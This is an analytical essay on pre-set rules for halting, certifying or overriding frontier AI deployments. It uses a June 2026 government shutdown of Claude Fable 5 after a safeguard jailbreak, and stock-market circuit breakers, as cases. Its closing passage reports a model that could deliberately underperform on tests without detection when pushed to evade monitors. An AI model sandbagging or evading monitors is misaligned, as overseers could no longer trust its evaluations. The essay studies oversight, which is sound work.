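# Pre-specified rules for halting, certifying or overriding a contested AI deployment

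## Halting, certifying and overriding: the decisions a protocol assigns

A company that builds a powerful AI model has to decide whether to train it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to sell it. A deployment decision is contested when people with a stake or a duty in it disagree about whether to run, release, restrict or withdraw the model, as they often do. Safety staff may want another month of tests, an outside evaluator may report a dangerous ability, a government may object on national security grounds, and managers may think the model is ready. A decision protocol is a set of rules, written before the dispute, that specifies what triggers the decision, who makes it, by when, and how someone can reverse it.

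Stock exchanges and bank regulators have used such rules for decades. The rules at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are recent and patchy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released days earlier. There was no agreed procedure for such a dispute. Several heads of AI companies had begun to say that they would support a pause in development if their rivals paused too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, objected that these proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate.

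### Three powers

A halt is an order that stops all or part of a model's training, internal use or release. For example, a head of safety might order a partial halt after learning that her company's new model, in a test, wrote a working attack on a water utility's control software. She would take the model off the public service but leave it running for the engineers investigating the fault.

Certification is a formal finding, by a named person or body, that a model meets stated conditions for deployment. Suppose a company repairs a model that failed a test for cyber risk. Three weeks later, an outside laboratory repeats the test and finds no working attack in 200 attempts, and its director signs a statement that the model now meets the company's condition for cyber risk. The signature removes one obstacle to release but does not oblige the company to release the model.

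An override is a decision by an authorised person or body to proceed despite a halt, or to halt despite a clearance. During those three weeks, a hospital under attack asks to use the model. The chair of the company's board lets the hospital's security staff use it for 48 hours, while the halt stands for everyone else.

All of these acts change what happens to the model or what its owner may do with it. Advice, audits and published reports change what people know, and somebody else must then act on that knowledge. For this reason, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) does not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. Different people or bodies within one company can hold these powers. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal group at OpenAI recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a designate decides, and a committee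 of the controlling non-profit may halt a release. A simple test of whether someone has the power to stop a model or only to advise is whether the model would stop if they said stop and everyone else said go.

### Training, internal use and release

A rule written for one stage of a model's life may not cover the others. A model acquires its abilities in training and reaches customers or the public through external release. Internal deployment comes between the two. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it.

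Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt that internal use is the cautious option. Companies often run in-house "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read proprietary code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. A model used only internally attracts none of the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that released products do, so a regulator may not know that it exists.

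In June 2026, the US government intervened in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only at the release stage. Officials asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, objected that this slowed model releases but not training, so the gap between what the companies had and what the public had would widen.

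In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the pretraining of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Smaller-scale research inside the company continued, UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic is also trying a narrower halt, a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). During the wait, once the company has judged the model safe for internal use, its researchers may use it for security and safety work but not for research meant to make the next generation more capable.

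Legislators have covered the stages unevenly. The EU's AI Act applies to "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* reads the second phrase as the term for internal use. Kwon and Casper also think the Act probably covers a company's own use of a system, with a narrow exemption for systems that exist solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act (2025)* treats the question as open. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act expressly mention internal use. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, enforcement would begin only when a company releases a system externally, however dangerous its internal use might be. Amodei's proposals for federal law would close that gap by requiring a risk assessment at the start of training, at the start of internal use and before release, and by letting authorities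 block any of the three.

### The seven parts of a protocol

A complete protocol has seven parts, in roughly the order in which a dispute runs into them.

1. The trigger is the observable event or measurement that starts the protocol. It can be a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, at which stated safeguards become necessary. It can also be a harm threshold, a level of expected damage in deaths, injuries or money at which someone may or must order a halt.
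2. The decider inside the company is a named officer or committee. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body can halt deployment independently of the executives.
3. The decider outside the company may be a regulator, a court or an evaluator under contract. The rules have to state what this body can do when it disagrees with the company, since a right to see the evidence is no right to stop the model.
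4. The rule for disagreement includes a tie-breaking rule, which produces a decision when the deciders split or do not act in time, and an interim rule, which settles whether the model stays on or off while the dispute is open. If the dispute lasts long enough, the interim rule is in effect the decision.
5. The override clause names who may set a halt or a clearance aside, on what grounds and for how long.
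6. The certification clause states the conditions for starting or resuming and names the person who signs. A halt without one has no defined end.
7. The means of binding the company is whatever makes it costly to ignore the other parts, such as a contract, a licence or a statute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, touches on it in a parenthesis when he writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

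For most large developers, the closest equivalent to such a document is a frontier safety policy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes these policies as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced models at an acceptable level. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A typical policy lists dangerous abilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards the company must have ready before it continues development or deployment.

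Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for development only, and Cohere for neither. METR lists nine elements that recur across the policies, from capability thresholds to arrangements for updating the text, but its list includes no rule for handling disagreement and no override.

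Publishing a safety framework is common among AI developers but far from universal. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Mistral had promised one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a 2024 summit in Seoul, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the signatories that published nothing. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025 (2025)* notes that many of the measures in existing policies are voluntary. That is changing in some places, since SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

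### Why decide in advance

The economists Kydland and Prescott made the classic argument for fixing a rule ahead of time in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their example, a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will build no levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they expect that once the houses are there, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the army engineers then build dams. Although the government makes the best decision at each point given the facts, it ends up with houses it did not want and the bill for protecting them.

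Economists use the term time inconsistency when a plan that was best at the start no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, this happens because a policymaker who chooses again in the second period takes what people did in the first as given, and so ignores how their expectations of the second-period choice affected what they did. The problem can arise even if the policymaker is neither malicious nor short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising this was, because the problem appears even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

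The same reasoning applies fairly directly to a regulator and an AI developer. A developer who expects leniency signs up customers, rents computing capacity and fixes a launch date before the last safety test results arrive. A halt would then be very expensive, so the regulator allows the launch, and the next developer expects leniency too. If developers believed that a failed test would stop the launch regardless of the expense, they would have reason to leave time for repairs.

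It carries over less well to a company that binds itself, because the party making the promise also gains by breaking it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and a company that can rewrite its policy at will has not done that. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone notices a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested a two-year delay before new rules take effect. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. Frequent revision does not in itself weaken a policy, and two years would be far too slow for this industry, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

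Pressure at the moment of release is a separate reason to set rules in advance, and it doesn't depend on an economic model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, so voluntary commitments tend to erode. Pressure can also undo the use of a formal power within days. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to AI safety, so the case isn't an example of a failed halt. It is still a reason not to rely too heavily on written powers, because the board's right to dismiss him didn't make the dismissal last.

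De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares how two rival developers were treated. Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for nineteen days, while GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted rollout. Both happened within eight weeks, and neither was decided under published criteria. The difference may have been justified, but outsiders could not check. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that in October 2026 the government's review framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body whose tests would apply to every frontier-class model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin.

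### What rules leave undecided

Rules go wrong in cases that their writers did not foresee. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, return to the flood plain and imagine a river that almost never floods. When it does, it destroys the homes of people who took no foolish risk, and under a rule of no relief they get nothing. Similarly, an AI rule that halts every model able to find unknown flaws in software also takes the tool from defenders who would have repaired those flaws. Other rules fail because they omit a case. According to METR's comparison of December 2025, Meta's policy covered cyber, chemical and biological threats but not a model that escapes its operators' control. Meta has since added provisions on that.

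Better drafting can make a protocol more flexible, but its writers still have to anticipate the circumstances it will face. Buol and Vaughan distinguish a rule that prescribes one response in all circumstances from a rule that sets different responses for different circumstances in advance, such as relief of up to 10 percent of a home's value regardless of location. A protocol with several triggers and a limited override is the second, more flexible kind.

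The other objection, which seems to me more serious for AI, is that a rule moves discretion into the definition and measurement of the trigger, where it is harder to see. For example, a manager who may not ignore a failed test can still choose an easier one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act attach duties to internal use but leave the word "extensively" undefined, as Kwon and Casper observe. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer judges what counts as material. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a greatly improved model to build the next one, which requires someone to judge what counts as a great improvement.

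The rule still has some value because a company that must choose its test publicly, a year in advance, does so before it knows which result it will want. That advantage disappears when the judgement comes late, as when a developer decides whether a change is "material" while a launch is pending.

Buol and Vaughan's example of a failing bank shows the case for and against a fixed rule. Suppose supervisors must close any bank whose capital, the owners' own stake, falls below 5 percent of its assets. Supervisors with a choice would often spare such a bank to avoid the cost of liquidating it, and bankers, expecting this, would let their capital run down. The fixed trigger prevents that. But in a volatile market it may also close a bank that a well-informed supervisor would rightly have kept open, and supervisors with secure funding, insulation from politics and a reputation for firmness might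 be able to decide case by case without encouraging bankers to run down their capital. Since 1991, US law has left supervisors their discretion while a bank's capital ratio is above set thresholds and required them to respond in stated ways once it falls below. An AI protocol could do the same, but it would lack an equivalent of the capital ratio. Banks report their capital under common accounting standards, whereas METR found no common threshold across developers for what makes a capability dangerous, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

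## A shutdown with no agreed procedure: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, because Anthropic considered it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. On Friday evening the company switched off both for every customer because of an order from the US Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

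### A review that existed on paper

A week before the release, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order provided for a government-managed review window and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Participation was voluntary, and under Section 3(c), which Dean Ball reproduces in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The agencies had until July to set the programme up, so in early June there was no programme for Anthropic to go through.

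The two sides had dealt with each other informally instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the safeguards were tested for weeks before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company also claims the government explicitly approved the release. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. Several sources told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case. These claims are compatible if one office approved the launch while another expected more, but the reports don't identify the official who gave the approval or specify what it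 covered.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The two sides had also quarrelled over access to an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut the company off when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency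 export controls before Fable came out, so officials had considered using them before hearing of any flaw in Fable's safeguards.

### Thursday's call and Friday's order

Within about two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy added that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those of other companies. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites Politico as reporting that Amazon was responding to the administration's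 request for feedback.

On Friday Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others to decide on a response. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first tried to reach Amodei around noon, that the company offered them other senior executives, and that he joined about 75 minutes later. Officials say they first heard he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls "absolutely false". Amodei then took part in three calls with Bessent, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. He argued that they had misunderstood a limited finding, but they were "unmoved", according to the Politico account quoted by IAPP, because they felt Amazon's work gave them proof.

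The government set a ninety-minute deadline that day. Herrera and Nolan place it before the formal order, while Gizmodo treats it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick's letter warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to block everyone to be sure of excluding foreign nationals. Both models were offline by 10 pm, while the company's other models kept running.

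### Two descriptions of one flaw

The government's case has reached the public mainly through unnamed officials and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in its response, and a person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic disputes this, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within ninety minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

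The technical disagreement was about how much capability the bypass made available. Fox Business, reporting the officials' concerns, wrote that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said that it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published after the dispute had ended, says that in Amazon's report Fable identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

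Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, and Amazon and the government both had the report and could repeat the test. The officials gave no comparable detail for their larger claim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, later tested the safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both the original and the repaired versions "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that its senior officials had judged too weak to stay in service.

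A better argument for the government, which doesn't depend on the flaws Amazon found, starts from Anthropic's own statement that models of this class were too dangerous to give the public without safeguards. Safe release therefore depended on the safeguards holding, and outsiders had got past them, at least in part, within two days. An official who couldn't tell how much further the next group would get had some reason to worry, even if the first result was minor. Anthropic replied that narrow bypasses are unavoidable in every current model, and that it had said so at launch. It aimed to keep bypasses narrow or difficult and to watch for abuse. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

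Concern about Chinese access may have been another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Better classifiers on Fable would do little to address such access.

### How the models came back

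Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, with a meeting at the Commerce Department planned for Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

Lutnick first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, when he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Over 100 American companies and agencies on an attached list regained access, as did Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter didn't mention Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back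 first, which makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

Part of the settlement is public. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Users pay for this with more false alarms during ordinary coding. Fable hands blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing capacity for joint testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria:

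- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. The officials who issued the order might have scored it high, and the draft doesn't specify who would resolve the disagreement.

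Less is known about the standard Anthropic had to meet. After the letter of 26 June, Wingrove and Metz wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* that it was unclear what steps had satisfied the government. In a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick announced the end of the controls and said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He didn't say what the analysis measured. Investor.bg's *Anthropic се споразумя с администрацията на Тръмп за възстановяване на достъпа* reports that officials told the Wall Street Journal they had wanted both a repair and a procedure for avoiding such problems in future. It is also unclear whether the next developer must seek the same approval.

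### The dispute against the seven parts

No rule set in advance how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. If any bypass was enough, then, as Anthropic argued, no company could release a new model, but if only a universal jailbreak counted, Amazon's finding fell well short. The real threshold lay somewhere between the two. Nobody had decided whether to measure everything Fable could do or only what it added to tools already on the market, although Anthropic's whole defence assumed the second measure.

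**Who decides inside the company.** Officials waited over an hour for Amodei. The company offered substitutes, but it is unclear from the reports whether any of them had the power to withdraw or restrict the model. A protocol would name a deputy with that power for times when the chief executive can't be reached.

**The decider outside it.** Lutnick signed the order, but no one had the job of judging the technical evidence. The participants named in the Hindustan Times article and in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* came from the Treasury, the White House and the senior ranks of the Commerce Department. Neither article names anyone from CAISI, which had the relevant expertise and did its testing after the shutdown. Anthropic claimed it had prior approval, but if no particular office has the power to clear a model, a developer can't know how far it can rely on a clearance.

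Three calls ended without agreement, and there was no interim rule for what to do next. Fable stayed online while Anthropic and the government argued, and went offline when the government used its legal power. From then on, delay hurt only Anthropic. Sacks wrote that weekend, "The ball is in Anthropic's court." There was no quick way to appeal to a neutral technical body, which might have compared Fable with other models in a few days. Anthropic had challenged the Pentagon's label in court, but it tried to end this dispute by negotiation.

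**The override.** The order made no exception for hospitals, banks or software maintainers who were using the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It also barred some of Anthropic's researchers from the model the government wanted repaired. Two weeks after the order, the letter of 26 June created an exception for both groups.

Lutnick signed the finding that ended the halt for Mythos, so there was a named certifier but no published test. Officials reportedly began by asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, but eventually accepted one that stops a single known technique about 99% of the time. The compromise was probably sensible, but Anthropic couldn't have known on 12 June that such a safeguard would be enough.

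**The means of binding the company.** The government had a legal means of binding the company, and it worked within hours, but Congress had written the law for another purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department's doctrine of "deemed exports" counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it.

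A chatbot's answer may not count as an export, since the model stays on American servers. An essay in Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". In an exchange quoted by thezvi, Ball thought the executive probably had the authority, though he saw possible free-speech problems. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

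The order also fitted its purpose badly. It restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could use a bypass just as well. It became a general halt because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationality. A company that checked passports could have complied and kept the unrepaired model running for every American customer. According to Gizmodo, the letter also left out the cybersecurity concern and Jassy's call, so Anthropic couldn't tell from it what to repair.

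### What critics wanted, and the case for acting at once

Ball complained that he could find no written policy to criticise, only two hostile parties contradicting each other, and he had to write "it is not clear" at almost every step of his account. He compares the episode to a country with no drug regulator that tells a manufacturer testing is optional, then bans its medicine outright after the first patients go to hospital. He also faults Anthropic, writing that the company was free on paper to release Fable but was naïve to rely on that during a feud with the administration. He concludes that frontier developers now need explicit approval in practice, regardless of the executive order's wording. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) likewise described the controls as effectively a licensing regime. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6, which began on 26 June, fits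 that reading.

The blogger thezvi left open who was right about the bypass but condemned the order for coming without warning. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, called export controls a blunt tool for services that a company runs domestically and sells worldwide. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By 30 June it was asking for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

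A senior White House official defended the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The model was already public, with hundreds of millions of potential users, and a bypass can spread online overnight, while Congress can take years to pass a statute. Officials used the power they had, and if they believed that this bypass exposed banks and power grids, they could hardly have waited for Congress to design a procedure.

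That is a reasonable defence of what happened on the Friday night, because a government that must wait for complete evidence will sometimes act too late, and a mistaken halt of two or three days does fairly little harm. It is a weaker defence of the weeks that followed. Urgency doesn't explain why the letter gave no detailed reasons, or why the next steps were still unclear when the talks ended the following Tuesday. Congress could write a fast emergency power in advance, one that allows a halt on thin evidence, requires reasons within a day or two, and ends the halt unless a technical body confirms the danger.

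Such a power could also begin with a measure short of a shutdown. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, reports that Anthropic had earlier sent certain risky prompts to a less capable model as a stopgap. An order to do that for all security-related requests over the weekend would have covered Americans and foreigners alike and left Fable running for all other requests.

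## Setting the threshold that triggers a halt

When the US government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline, nobody had settled in advance how serious a flaw in the model's safeguards had to be to justify a shutdown. American stock exchanges had a similar gap in their rules on 6 May 2010. That afternoon the market dropped 9 percent and rebounded, and many shares traded at absurd prices for a few minutes. The exchanges then had to decide which of those trades to cancel.

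### A line drawn after the event

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel trades at prices 60 percent or more away from their level before the fall. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, more than 20,000 orders in over 300 securities met that threshold, while many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, list 1,682 trades at a loss of 50 to 60 percent and 1,056 at a loss of 60 to 70 percent. The rule returned shares to someone who had sold at 61 percent below the earlier price but not to someone who had sold at 59 percent below it.

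The lack of a known threshold for cancelling trades also affected traders while prices were still falling. Some firms' automated systems had shut down, and their traders had to decide whether to keep trading. FOW lists the chance that trades would later be cancelled among the factors they considered. This gave buyers who might have steadied a share's price a reason to stay out of the market.

The exchanges had broken no rule. Under rules that the SEC (2009) had announced the year before, an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than a set percentage: 10 percent for shares under $25, 5 percent for shares between $25 and $50, and 3 percent for shares above $50. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) explains that these percentages were minimums. An exchange could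 choose any higher threshold, and on 6 May the exchanges chose 60 percent.

The order, issued that September, removed most of this choice. If an event involves 20 or more securities, the exchanges must cancel every trade at least 30 percent from the reference price. If it involves 5 to 19, the threshold is 10 percent. Some shares have their own circuit breaker, a five-minute pause after a 10 percent move within five minutes (SEC, 2010). For these shares, the old thresholds of 10, 5 and 3 percent became fixed. Exchanges may weigh other factors, such as news or volatility, only in smaller events. Under these rules, the 6 May threshold for shares without their own breaker would have been 30 percent instead of the 60 percent the exchanges chose.

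The exchanges kept some discretion over the reference price, the price from which they measure the fall. In the largest events, they still choose which moment's price to use. Two firms that commented on the proposal, BlackRock and CSS, objected that this might leave the process as arbitrary as before. BATS, one of the exchanges, replied that the last sale is sometimes the wrong starting point. That is true in a crash, when the last sale may itself have been at an absurd price.

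The same difficulty was central to the Fable dispute, because the two sides measured the bypass from different starting points. A number in an AI protocol is of little use unless the protocol also specifies the baseline it is measured from.

### Circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading while prices are still falling, whereas cancelling trades repairs damage afterwards. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes rules triggered by a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from its previous close. Falls of 7 percent and 13 percent each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. After 3:25 pm, only the 20 percent trigger applies.

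Regulators needed several attempts to find these numbers. The first breakers, adopted in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 or 400 points. As the index rose, those point drops became smaller in percentage terms, and the SEC raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in 1997. That October the breakers halted trading for the first time, after a drop of 350 points, or only 4.5 percent. In 1998 the SEC switched to triggers of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The market fell 9 percent in the crash of May 2010 without triggering a halt, so in 2012 the SEC lowered the triggers to their present levels.

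The market first reached the new triggers in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set off the 7 percent halt four times in ten days. The times and closing falls below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with industry advisers.

| Date in March 2020 | Index reached a 7% fall | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | 7.6% |
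| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. Nobody had to persuade an official that the fall was serious. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities in each halt. About 5,000 options trades went through despite the halts, but the options markets cancelled them.

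The benefit of the halts is less clear. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. The SEC agreed that the mechanism had worked as designed and had done no apparent harm, but called the evidence on volatility "not conclusive". It made the rules permanent anyway, and required the exchanges to submit an analysis within six months of any future halt.

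People have long worried that a nearby threshold speeds up selling. If traders expect the market to close when it has fallen 7 percent, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6 percent, and their selling brings on the halt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*, the 1998 change came partly from concern that the existing breakers might spark panic selling. In October 1997 the market had reopened after its first halt and promptly fallen to the second trigger. The second threshold may have sped up that fall, or the market may still have had more bad news to absorb.

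The research on March 2020 does not settle the matter, because its main findings concern what happened after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade group, announced a study of the four halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to the text DerivSource reprinted, the study found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the market reopened, which could be true even if traders had rushed to sell beforehand. On 16 March, at least, a rush during regular trading can't have caused the halt, because regular trading had lasted one second.

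An AI developer near a threshold also has a reason to release a model before the next round of tests or to test it less thoroughly. The problem may well be worse in AI than in stock markets, because developers run most of the tests on their own models, whereas traders don't calculate the S&P 500, the index whose fall triggers a trading halt.

### What an AI threshold can measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the simplest quantity to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out models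 that deserve a closer look.

A training-compute threshold for halting would fail the way the Dow's 250-point threshold did. If developers learn to build more capable models with the same number of operations, a dangerous model can stay below the threshold while harmless ones exceed it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable with better prompts or software tools, which add nothing to its training compute.

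Developers usually run the tests that determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, sometimes with help from outside laboratories. Koessler and colleagues think capability is a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself, and they want companies to rely on capability thresholds for now.

Tests can understate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of a model released that September and describes the results as a lower bound, since longer runs or better tools might bring out more ability. One test has 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, with a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent, above the threshold.

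Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. Another danger is that a model might do badly on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

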